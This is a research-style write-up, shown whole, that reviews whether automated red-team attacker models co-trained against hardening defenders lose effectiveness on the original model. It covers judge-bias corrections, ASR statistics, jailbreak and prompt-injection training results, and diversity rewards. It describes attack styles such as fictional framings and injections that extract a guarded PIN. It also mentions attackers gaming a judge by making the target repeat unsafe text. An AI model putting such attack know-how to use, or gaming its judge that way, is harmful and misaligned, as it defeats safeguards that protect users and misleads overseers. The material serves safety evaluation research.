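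Every cell in a column needs the same requests, the same judge, the same sampling settings and the same number of attempts. Otherwise the difference between two attackers may come from the test. Even a single judge can make equal attackers look unequal, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show with a short formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

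Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each model's answers, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge counted 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second.

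This is mainly a problem for comparisons along a row, where the defender changes. The D0 column is safer because the same model writes all the answers. It isn't completely safe, since Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's errors can also vary with the type of attack, and the attacker's style is exactly what changes during training. The remedy is for people to check a sample of verdicts for each attacker and estimate both error rates. Solving the formula for α then gives a corrected success rate:

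$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both models in the example. More requests would not have helped, because they reduce random error but not the judge's bias.

A second judge that had no part in the training can show whether the attacker's gains came from exploiting the first.

### How repeated attempts hide a loss

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. An attacker whose success rate has dropped from 80% to 10% per attempt would therefore still succeed on more than half of the requests in a test that allows eight attempts.

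The effect hides even more of the forgetting in the first matrix. With eight independent attempts, A0's success rate rises from 80% to almost 100%, and A2's rises from 25% to 90%. The forgetting score falls from .55 to .10, though neither attacker has changed.

In practice, the chance of success varies between requests. If an attack always works on one request in ten and never works on the rest, it averages 10% per attempt, and eight attempts still succeed on only 10% of requests. With that same average, ASR@8 could be anywhere from 10% to 57%, depending on how the successes are spread across requests.

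ASR@8 can therefore also detect narrowing that ASR@1 misses. An attacker that succeeds half the time on every request has an ASR@1 of 50% and an ASR@8 of 99.6%. If it narrows to attacks that always work on half of the requests and never on the rest, its ASR@1 stays at 50% while its ASR@8 drops to 50%. The same eight attempts are enough to calculate both numbers.

The matrix should also include a row for the unaltered requests. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study without rewriting them. They tried each request 50 times at a high temperature (a setting that makes answers more random), and 83% succeeded at least once. Some of the requests were not very harmful to begin with, so this figure is a poor measure of how unsafe the model is. But it shows that a rewriter can have a high ASR@50 without contributing much.

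### How large a difference has to be

With 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, one measurement has a standard error of 5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual formula for comparing two independent results, which here works out as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.071$$

The conventional threshold for a real difference is 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points. The invented loss of 55 points is well above this threshold, but a loss of 10 points would be too small to reach it. With the 26 requests in Tava's evaluation set and one attempt per request, the threshold would be 27 points.

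Testing both attackers on the same requests can lower the threshold considerably, because some requests are easy for almost any attacker and others are hard for all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question wherever possible. For example, an early attacker might succeed on 55 of 100 requests and a later one on 45. If the later attacker lost 12 requests and gained 2, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, and the fall of 10 points is nearly three times that. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the standard error is 7 points, so comparing the attackers request by request has hardly helped.

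Making several attempts per request improves precision, but by less than the number of attempts suggests. Eight attempts at each of 100 requests give 800 results. If these were all independent, the threshold would be about 5 points, but attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the right figure is between 5 and 14. It is safest to estimate the error by resampling whole requests, each with all of its attempts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

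One check that needs little compute is to test the same attacker twice against the default, using different random samples. Any apparent forgetting between the two tests is noise, and a claimed loss should be clearly larger than that noise.

None of this covers variation between training runs. A narrow error bar on one attacker shows only that the loss in that run was measured precisely, and a second run with another random seed might lose nothing. Three seeds are better than one, but still few. If three runs lost 55, 40 and 10 points, the average loss would be 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to +92. Losses of 55, 50 and 45 would give an interval from about 38 to 62.

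### Has the attacker lost the old attacks or stopped using them?

The answer matters to a red team, because an attack that the model can still write may be quick to bring back.

The first step is to keep the old attacks. Wallace and colleagues store attacks from past attacker runs and reuse them to test defenders, but stored attacks can also help diagnose the attacker. If A0's stored attacks still work on the default model, the model and the judge have not changed, and the fall in A2's score must come from what A2 now writes. If the old attacks have stopped working, something is wrong with the test. For example, a company may have updated a model without changing its name.

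The next step is to calculate how probable the stored attacks are under A2. This needs access to the attacker's weights but no new answers from any defender. A large drop in probability means the attacker has moved away from those attacks.

The drop in probability can overstate how much the attacker has forgotten. Text that A0 wrote is on average more probable under A0 than under any other model, so almost any further training will produce a drop. Small changes also multiply across tokens. If each token of a 100-token attack becomes 5% less likely, the whole text keeps only 0.6% of its original probability, even though A2 may be writing an equally good attack in slightly different words. The control attacker, which trained only against the default, gives a baseline for the ordinary drop.

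Brief retraining is a more direct test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, which seems too fast for so many facts to have been erased. They retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions for one pass and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and to 96% for a copy from the end of training. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept most of the facts.

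Something similar happened with safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples cut its rate of resisting harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 0%. Then training it on refusals of ten harmful requests brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the old training survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a model to refuse in general.

The same problem arises with a retrained rewriter. A few examples of an attack style can carry over to new requests, so it is more like a habit of refusing than a fact about one person. A fast recovery on unseen requests doesn't prove that A2 had kept the old skill, so the tester also has to give the same retraining to an attacker that never learned the old attacks. If A2 gets back to .80 in 20 steps and the other attacker needs 400 to reach it, A2 had kept some of the old skill, but if both need 20, the attacks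 are just easy to learn.

The result also depends on the retraining method, because GRPO could be slow to recover an attack that has become rare, even if the attacker would write it well when asked. The easiest test is to ask A2 to use the old style. The next easiest is to fine-tune it on a few stored attacks. A short GRPO run against the default then shows whether ordinary training would restore the old attacks.

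The timing of the measurement can mislead too. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of facts and then fine-tuned it only on new facts, whose answers resembled those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on new facts, and then slowly declined. They trace the collapse to a shift of all the old representations in the same direction. The shift hid the facts without erasing them, and it shrank once the model had learned the new facts. The slow decline came from changes to individual facts, which built up over time and did not reverse.

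Attack styles may not behave like facts about invented people, but if they do, a checkpoint saved just after the defender changes could show a large loss that mostly disappears a few updates later. One saved during the recovery could look fine shortly before the lasting decline begins. It is therefore worth testing the attacker against the default several times within each round, and the D0 column takes little enough compute to allow that.

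## Have trained attackers been seen to lose ground against the original model?

The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that trained attackers do not lose ground. For example, Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's later attackers beat old defenders more often than its early attackers did. Direct evidence of loss would be a co-trained attacker scoring lower on the original model than one of its own earlier checkpoints. A co-trained attacker scoring lower there than an attacker trained only on the original model would also be informative, although the co-trained attacker might have improved less rather than forgotten anything. The closest evidence to either is a remark by Wallace and colleagues about a comparison whose data they do not show.

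### New attackers and old defenders in GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues tested old defenders in a small self-play experiment, separate from the main GPT-Red run. The attacker started as a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and the defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models. In these tasks, the defender has an instruction from a high-priority source, such as a system message telling it never to reveal a PIN. The attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break that instruction. This is prompt injection, so the experiment doesn't test whether the defender refuses harmful requests.

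They ran saved attackers against saved defenders from earlier and later in the run. The later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" against all the defenders, and the early attackers were poor. The earliest defenders had undergone little hardening, so the results against them are close to the D0 column of a cross-play matrix, and scores in that column rise with later attackers. "Nearly" allows for a few reversals, but a fall from .80 to .25, as in the first invented matrix, would hardly fit it.

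During training, though, this attacker could send draft attacks to the defender, read the results and revise its attack before submitting it. If it could also do this in the checkpoint test, a late attacker might have lost all its old attacks and still scored well against an old defender by working out from scratch how to beat it. An ordinary rewriter has to write its attack before seeing any response, so it could not recover this way.

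The replay test that Wallace and colleagues ran avoids this problem, because a stored attack can't adapt. The attacks from the main GPT-Red run succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so they still work against older defenders. But the replay can't show how well an earlier attacker would have done against the same old models. Suppose the stored attacks succeed 30% of the time on a new model and 60% on an old one. The replay would give these same figures whether an early attacker had reached 40% on the old model, which would mean GPT-Red has improved, or 80%, which would mean it has lost ground.

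GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5, the model it started from, at attacking GPT-5.1. The scenarios came from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and both attackers could query the defender. GPT-5.1 is a fair proxy for a default configuration, because OpenAI only began training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2. So after a long training run against tougher models, GPT-Red was better at attacking this older one than it had been at the start, though it may have been better still halfway through. GPT-Red trained against a range of past models, and GPT-5.1 may have been one of them.

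In the same scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% on GPT-5.6. So it did better against GPT-5.3 than against GPT-5.5, the newest model it had trained on. An attacker that had badly overfitted to its latest opponents would have done better against GPT-5.5.

In another comparison, the attackers had to steal data from a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, with ten scenarios and three runs per attacker. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, and GPT-Red got further on the hard ones. If training against strong defenders had made GPT-Red lose its simpler attacks, it should have fallen behind on the easy tasks.

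Wallace and colleagues come closest to reporting a loss in a remark about attackers trained without a learning defender. They found that these attackers were better only "narrowly", mainly against the defender they had trained on, and worse against unseen defenders. The attackers were also more likely to settle on a few attack strategies.

If that frozen defender was the original model, the self-play attackers did worse against it than attackers that had specialised in it. The self-play attackers would probably have improved less rather than lost ground, since the checkpoint test suggests that they did not get worse. But the remark also means that attackers overfitted more when the defender was fixed than when it kept changing. A changing defender may push the attacker towards methods that work on several versions, in which case co-training would reduce overfitting.

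### A rewriter against a hardening guard

The attackers in *Peer Pressure* are more like the rewriter in the X/Y game. Each of the four is a small set of trained weights (a LoRA adapter) on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Each is given only the harmful request and writes its prompt without trying out any drafts. The defence that hardens is a guard, a classifier that decides whether to block the prompt. The target model behind the guard, Qwen3.5-9B, never changes. An attack succeeds if the prompt gets past the guard and the target gives a harmful answer.

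The published results fill seven cells of a cross-play matrix:

| Attacker | WildGuard | Guard at 25% of training | Guard at 50% | Final guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 12.4% | – | – | – |
| At 25% of training | – | – | – | 5.1% |
| At 50% | – | – | – | 6.4% |
| Final | 27.8% | 38.2% | 31.5% | 9.3% |

WildGuard, a guard from another project, took no part in the training. Its column is the only one that has results for both an early and a late attacker against a guard from before the hardening. With 320 requests, the 15.4-point rise is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

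WildGuard is also a reasonable stand-in for the starting version of the co-trained guard. The two are the same size, were trained on the same data, and let through almost the same share of successful attacks on WildGuardTest (8.9% for WildGuard and 9.2% for the starting guard). The attacker therefore probably improved against the original guard too. But its success against WildGuard was measured only twice, so it could have peaked at 35% halfway through training and then declined.

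In the bottom row, the final attacker does much better against older guards than against the current one, so the guards have improved. In the last column, later attackers do better against the final guard than earlier ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the guard does not forget old tactics. Neither includes an early attacker against an early guard, so we can't tell whether the final attacker has lost ground against the older guards. Its 38.2% against the guard from 25% of training would be a loss of about 12 points if the attacker from that stage had beaten that guard half the time, but a gain of about 18 if it had done so 20% of the time.

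The reward partly protects the attacker's success against the unguarded target, which is the default configuration in the strictest sense. A prompt is rewarded only if the target gives a harmful answer, so every attack that succeeds against a guard would also work without one. The final attacker's success rate against the unguarded target should therefore be at least 38.2%. That rate could still have fallen during training, because the attacker may have dropped prompts that the target would have answered but the guard had learned to block. For example, if 60% of its early prompts had drawn harmful answers from the target but only 45% of its final ones did, it would have lost ground against the target even while getting past the guard more often.

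*Peer Pressure* includes a fuller cross-play matrix for a different task, in which attackers hide a security weakness in a code change and reviewers try to spot it. Later attackers evaded earlier reviewers more often, as in GPT-Red. The researchers split the matrix into each attacker's general strength, each reviewer's general strength and a remainder specific to each pair. The remainder varied six times as much as sampling noise would explain. They see this as a hint that attackers and reviewers specialise in each other on top of their general skill, but caution that success rates close to zero could produce the same pattern.

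The code experiments also include a potentially more direct result, a rise in the attacker's success against the initial reviewer from 0.19 to 0.37. The main text presents this as part of the co-training, but an appendix describes a run in which only the attacker trained. If the appendix is right, the rise is what one would expect from any attacker trained against a fixed reviewer, and it isn't evidence about co-training.

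### Two co-trained attackers on the untouched base

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested co-trained attackers on the untouched base model. They argue that Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender, weakens the attacker because each improvement to the defence also changes the weights used to generate attacks. Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and gives each role its own LoRA adapter.

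Each method's attacker rewrote the same 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and counted only those that gave substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Size | ASR, base model | ASR, other method's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 3B | 18% | 6% |
| ABS | 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam | 7B | 9% | 6% |
| ABS | 7B | 24% | 18% |

The base-model scores allow a fair comparison because both attackers of a given size faced the same opponent. ABS leads by 17 points at the smaller size and 15 at the larger, nearly three standard errors each time. The last column is harder to interpret because the ABS attacker faced the Self-RedTeam defender and vice versa, so a higher score could mean a better attacker or a weaker defender.

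Both attackers had trained against a changing defender, so the gap between them can't be the effect of co-training itself. It could be an effect of sharing weights. La Malfa and colleagues support this with a short calculation, but the calculation needs another term to distinguish a weaker attacker from a stronger defender. Let $g_D$ be the direction in which training moves the shared weights to improve the defence, and $g_A$ the direction that would improve the attacks. After a small defender update with learning rate η, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

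$$\Delta J_A \approx \eta\,\bigl(\langle g_A, g_D\rangle - \lVert g_D\rVert^2\bigr)$$

La Malfa and colleagues give only the inner product, $\langle g_A, g_D\rangle$, which is the effect of sharing weights. It is negative if the update that improves the defence also makes the attacks worse, and positive if it makes them better. They leave out a second term, which would remain even if the two roles had separate weights. Because the game is zero-sum, a better defence lowers the attacker's reward even if the attacks stay the same. Scoring the attacker on a fixed model removes this second term, so the base-model test is better evidence of whether the attacks have got worse than a training curve is.

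If shared weights are the cause, the model gets worse at writing attacks because it is learning to resist them, and it would probably do worse against any target. This general damage differs from adversary overfitting, which would also require a gain against the current defender. La Malfa and colleagues don't compare earlier and later checkpoints, so it isn't clear that the Self-RedTeam attacker ever did better than 18% or 9%.

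The two methods also produce different attacks. ABS attacks averaged 233 tokens at the smaller size and 251 at the larger, compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's attacks tended to restate the request directly, while ABS wrapped it in an elaborate scenario. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to the longer and more varied wording. The adapters may have settled on a more effective style by chance.

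All four attackers did better against the base model than against the hardened defender they faced, by between 3 and 18 points. This is reassuring, but the hardening was fairly mild. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest, Self-RedTeam reduced the 3B defender's ASR from 28.2% to 23.4%, and ABS reduced it to 12.2%. At 7B, it fell from 27.9% to 17.8% with Self-RedTeam and 16.9% with ABS. When old attacks still work reasonably well, training puts little pressure on the attacker to abandon them. A more informative test would use a defender like MAGIC's, which let through only 2.3% of WildGuardTest attacks after co-training.

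### From GPT-4.1 to three unfamiliar models

Bullwinkel and colleagues show how much success an attacker can lose when a different model replaces its target. Their single-turn attacker was trained against GPT-4.1, and its success rate on the HarmBench requests fell by an average of 13.8 points when it faced Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B instead. Their multi-turn attacker, which reads each answer before writing its next prompt and has up to five turns, fell by only 5.5 points, from 91.0% to an average of 85.5%.

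On held-out requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the training requests, the single-turn attacker fell by an average of 6.4 points, while the multi-turn attacker gained half a point. An attacker specialised in one model can apparently make up for most of the mismatch if it receives the new model's answers. But five turns also give it more chances to succeed, and these results can't separate the two advantages. An attacker that wrote all five prompts in advance would be the right comparison.

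These are differences between models, and there is no earlier checkpoint for comparison. The single-turn attacker's 61.0% against Llama could be the highest score it ever reached there, which would mean that training on GPT-4.1 also helped against Llama, but by less.

The drops of 6 to 14 points for single-turn attacks are probably larger than we would see between two versions of the same model, at least when the hardening is light, because a hardened model is much more like its default version than Llama is like GPT-4.1.

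Bullwinkel and colleagues also co-trained attackers against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would be the more relevant case. Their main results for those runs are the defenders' scores on fixed sets of prompts. In the training curves, the attacker's reward fell as the defender became safer, then both measures fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps. As with the other training curves, the fall could come from a weaker attacker or a stronger defender.

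### A fall to zero in a student project

*Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford student project by Villalta, Lopez and Correa, reports the steepest fall in an attacker's success. In their attacker, a small policy chooses one of five ways to edit a jailbreak template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a language model makes the edit. The attacker gets up to five turns with the target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After each of four training cycles, the students fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks that had worked.

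When the policy trained but the editing model stayed fixed, success rates at the end of the four cycles were 31%, 13%, zero and zero. When the editing model trained as well, they were 44%, 38%, zero and zero. These declines suggest that the attacker was struggling, but Villalta and colleagues did not run the late attackers against the original target again, so we don't know how well those attackers would have done against it.

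Still, other figures in the paper suggest that forgetting was not the main cause. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, stayed near 1.60 in every cycle. The maximum for five options is ln 5, or about 1.609, so the policy was choosing edits almost at random throughout and had hardly any learned preference to forget. In the run with the fixed editing model, the attacker therefore can't have changed much, and the target's training must account for nearly all of the fall.

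The editing model in the other run was also unlikely to forget how to attack the original target, because Villalta and colleagues kept all its past successes as training data. After the last cycle, 147 of the 241 examples were edits that had worked on the original target. The third and fourth cycles added only two examples between them, so the model was still training mostly on attacks against the original.

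A third run trained both parts of the attacker against the original target, which stayed fixed, so no hardened opponent was involved. The attacker still appeared to lose ground against the original model. It reached its best result, 69%, in the fourth cycle and finished at 25% six epochs later.

However, each figure comes from only 16 attempts, so the drop is from 11 successes to 4. If an attacker had a steady 45% success rate, its best score across 15 epochs of 16 attempts would average about 66%, and it would finish with 4 or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The apparent loss of 44 points could easily be noise. This is why the peak and final scores need separate test samples, especially in small experiments.

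The project's judge also sometimes counted an attack as successful when the target was just repeating unsafe text from it, as Villalta and colleagues found by reading some of the successful conversations. An attacker trained on such rewards may learn to make the target repeat its words. Training the target to refuse those prompts would stop this from working without making the target much safer.

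### Which differences matter

The tests differ in several ways that could affect whether a loss appears:

| Test | What the attacker had to beat | Feedback before the final attack | Difference between defenders | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, checkpoints | Instruction priorities | Yes, in training | Checkpoints from one run | One task |
| Wallace and colleagues, replay | Mainly instruction priorities | No, stored attacks | Several GPT releases | A sample of attacks from one run |
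| *Peer Pressure*, jailbreaks | Guard and refusals | No | Guards before, during and after co-training | 320 requests, 12 seeds |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Refusals | No | Base and mildly hardened models | 100 requests, two model sizes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Refusals | Only when multi-turn | Models from different companies | Two benchmarks, three new targets |
| Villalta and colleagues | Refusals | Yes, up to five turns | Three rounds of fine-tuning | 16 attempts per epoch |

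Feedback from the target explains only part of the pattern. The attackers that could adapt did well against unfamiliar defenders in two of the projects, and the single-turn attacker in Bullwinkel and colleagues lost the most ground. But the replayed GPT-Red attacks and the rewriters in *Peer Pressure* both did better against older defenders, even though the replayed attacks could not adapt and the rewriters saw no response before submitting.

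How closely the defenders are related seems to matter more. An older guard in *Peer Pressure* is a less trained version of the current one, and training mostly taught the guard to catch more attacks. The later GPT models were likewise trained more to resist injections, so a strong attack on a newer version will usually work on an older one too. Llama is not an earlier version of GPT-4.1, so an attack can depend on a weakness that only GPT-4.1 has.

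Some of these results also depend on the kind of defence. Retraining a target can create new weaknesses in it, which a guard that only blocks prompts can't do. The evidence that later attacks work well on older defenders comes mostly from work on guards and prompt injections, and may not apply to a chatbot whose refusals have been retrained several times.

Variation between runs could also account for some of the differences. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their co-training with three random seeds, and the defender's ASR on one set of adversarial prompts had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation rose to 16.9 points when they skipped the attacker's initial training. Those figures are for defenders, but attackers trained in the same runs could vary as much. A gap of 15 to 17 points between an ABS attacker and a Self-RedTeam attacker is large for 100 requests, but not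 compared with variation of that size between runs.

In the X/Y game, the rewriter gets no feedback before it writes, and the target's weights change. Of these projects, only the one by La Malfa and colleagues tested co-trained attackers of that kind on the original model, and it compared finished attackers with each other. Throughout training, Tava scored attackers on the untrained defender, and their success against it rose.

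## Would rewarding varied attacks prevent the loss?

Rewarding variety would probably prevent only part of the loss. It can keep an old attack in use only if the attack counts as different from the others and the bonus makes up for how rarely the attack works on the hardened model. The attacker can also collect the bonus by varying its wording, or by writing unusual attacks that work on no model.

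It is also unclear how often narrowing causes a loss. Tava trained attackers that became almost 40% less varied while their success against the original defender went up.

### Less variety and more success

Tava's first study runs the same co-training set-up with three random seeds. The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B and the defender is the much smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker updates twice against the current defender. The defender then learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it just gave. It trains on at most 64 successful attacks, plus 32 harmless prompts that keep it from refusing everything.

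After every update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 held-out requests. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gives a distance between any two attacks, which is close to zero if they mean nearly the same thing. Tava compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

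Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request b after u updates, and ADR stands for attack diversity retention. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker is as varied as it was before training, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter of its variety. These are the results after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates:

| Run | ADR | ASR@1, untrained defender | ASR@8, untrained defender | Growth in attack length |
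|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 4% → 73% | 15% → 100% | 1.89 times |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0% → 58% | 23% → 100% | 1.16 times |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0% → 81% | 19% → 100% | 2.07 times |

An attacker can use a much narrower range of attacks and still improve against the untrained defender, which is the default configuration here. In two of the runs, attack variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its initial level before its long decline.

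Part of the decline comes from the attacks getting longer, which happened in every run. Even before training, long attacks on the same request were more alike on this measure than short ones. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADR was 0.68 to 0.72 instead of 0.61 to 0.63. The attacks had still become less varied, but probably by closer to 30% than 40%.

The mix of attack types also changed. Tava labelled each successful training attack with the nearest of seven descriptions. Among the 541 successes in the first three updates of all three runs, 53% asked for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list. Among the 5,616 successes in the last three updates, only 16% did, while 63% used a hypothetical or fictional framing. But the number of change-of-form successes roughly tripled, from about 290 to about 880, out of 13,824 attacks in each period, even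 though the later attacks faced a stronger defender. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can no longer use a type of attack.

The first run comes closest to showing a loss. Its attacker succeeded on the first attempt for 92% of the 26 requests after round 8, but two samples taken after round 12 gave 85% and 73%. Both of those samples came from the same attacker, so the gap between them is noise. The drop from 92% to 73% is just short of two standard errors, and the 92% may have been a lucky peak. A test with more requests would be needed to tell whether this attacker had forgotten anything.

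### The same narrowing with a frozen defender

In the follow-up, Tava compared the co-trained and frozen-defender runs described earlier with a third run, which used co-training but halved the attacker's learning rate. All three started from the same models and seed. The success rates below are again measured against the untrained defender and cover all eight attacks on each request.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
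|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender than in co-training, but by iteration 24 the two attackers were about equally narrow. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the early gap. At iteration 12, the average ADR across this co-trained run and the three from the first study was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the frozen run was about three standard deviations below that average. So the changing defender seems to have delayed the narrowing here.

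The frozen run is also a control for adversary overfitting. If the co-trained attacker had overfitted, it should have done worse than this control against the default, but it did 16 points better at iteration 24. This lead could easily be luck. On first attempts at that stage, the four co-trained attackers succeeded 58%, 73%, 81% and 96% of the time, an average of 77%, and the attacker with the frozen defender also scored 77%. On these figures, co-training neither helped nor harmed the attacker's success against the default.

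The hardening was fairly mild. Each defender update took only about 12 optimizer steps, and late in the co-trained run the attacker still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time against the current defender. A much tougher defender could make the attacker abandon attacks that it kept using in these runs. Each condition in the follow-up also had only one run, and the same classifier judged every attack in both studies.

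Tava traces the narrowing to the success-only reward. In every update examined, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. An attack that resembled a success from the previous iteration was 10 to 15 points more likely to succeed. Halving the learning rate slowed the narrowing but did not stop it. Tava suggests adding a reward for differences between attacks, but the runs didn't test this because the weight on novelty was zero throughout.

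### More variety under self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports a more lasting benefit from self-play, where the defender changes during training. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from a model trained only to beat a fixed defender. Variety rose during self-play but fell during training against the fixed defender.

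The Tava and Self-RedTeam results may disagree partly because the two projects measured different things. Tava compares attacks on the same request, while the Self-RedTeam comparison covers attacks on many requests. In that comparison, the attacker with the fixed defender kept returning to a few topics, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the request was about. Late in training, only about half of its rewrites still matched the original request in being harmful or harmless. Some of its lost variety was therefore intent drift, with different requests turning into the same one.

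The result could also depend on when variety is measured. At iteration 12, Tava's co-trained attacker was nearly twice as varied as the one with the frozen defender, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that co-training preserves variety. By iteration 24, the difference had almost disappeared. A changing defender wasn't enough to keep attacks varied in Self-RedTeam either, where self-play without the private reasoning step produced the least varied attacks of all the methods compared.

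Neither project used a reward for variety, so their results show how variety changes without one. Whether such a reward would preserve an old attack depends on what counts as "different".

### How a variety reward treats an old attack

The simplest kind is an in-batch bonus, which pays each attack for its distance from the others that the attacker writes for the same request:

$$r_i = s_i + \frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{dist}(a_i,a_j)$$

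Here $s_i$ is 1 if attack $a_i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, G is the number of attacks in the group, and λ sets the size of the bonus. In the X/Y game, X succeeds 80% of the time against the default and 5% against the hardened model, while Y succeeds 10% and 60% of the time. Suppose the distance is 1 between an X and a Y and 0 between two attacks of the same type. If X makes up a share p of a large group, an X earns 0.05 + λ(1 − p) on average against the hardened model, and a Y earns 0.60 + λp. The shares stop changing when the two are equal:

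$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{0.55}{\lambda}\right)$$

X still disappears if λ is 0.55 or less, because the bonus must exceed the gap in success rates to keep X in use. With λ = 1, X settles at 22.5% of attacks.

That threshold would be much lower in a run like Tava's, where attacks with the most common opening led the rest by only 5 to 16 points. With a gap of 0.10, a bonus of λ = 0.3 would hold the weaker type at a third of the group. But small gaps arise when the old attacks still work reasonably well against the current defender, which is when training puts the least pressure on the attacker to abandon them. A harder defender creates a larger gap, which requires a larger bonus.

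Sampling in proportion to reward works differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the attacker towards whatever scores highest, whereas a generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p(a) \propto R(a)$$

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to red-teaming in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*. In the X/Y game, if both types have equally many possible wordings, X would keep a 7.7% share (0.05 / 0.65) against the hardened model. This share is sensitive to how the reward is scaled. Squaring the success rates, which makes the attacker favour the best attacks more strongly, would cut it to 0.7%.

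An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being unpredictable. If it were applied directly to the choice between X and Y, with a weight α and no other penalty, it would work like the KL penalty with a base model that writes X and Y equally often. X would still make up 25% of attacks at α = 0.5, but only 0.4% at α = 0.1.

The table shows the effect of each reward after the attacker has trained against the hardened model for a long time. The last column assumes eight independent attempts at each request.

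| Reward | Share of X | ASR, hardened | ASR, default | ASR@8, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0% | 60% | 10% | 57% |
| In-batch bonus, λ = 1 | 22.5% | 48% | 26% | 91% |
| Proportional sampling | 7.7% | 56% | 15% | 74% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 27% | 92% |

The ranking of the methods isn't meaningful because it depends on the weights. In a game with only two attacks, each method can only set the share of X. Each 10-point increase in that share raises the ASR against the default model by 7 points and lowers the ASR against the hardened model by 5.5 points. None of the rewards brings the default ASR close to its original 76.5%.

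The effect on ASR@8 is much larger, because a red team that makes several attempts at each request needs X to turn up only occasionally. Even a modest share of X is also enough for training to reinforce it quickly if the default model comes back as an opponent. For a red team that gets only one attempt, a variety reward is a poor substitute for an attacker with information about which model it is facing.

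### Penalties for repeating the past

A novelty reward can compare each new attack with a store of earlier ones instead of with the rest of its group. This approach was common in 2024. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues) added a reward for novelty to the usual reward for success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues) rewarded attacks for differing from past attempts. Newer projects still use the same idea.

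One of them is the co-training method that Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, introduce. It trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. The attacker earns points for successful attacks and for keeping the original meaning, and pays a penalty for resembling earlier successes:

$$P_{\text{div}} = 2\,(e^{kb}-1) + 4\,(e^{kc}-1), \qquad k = \ln\tfrac{11}{6}$$
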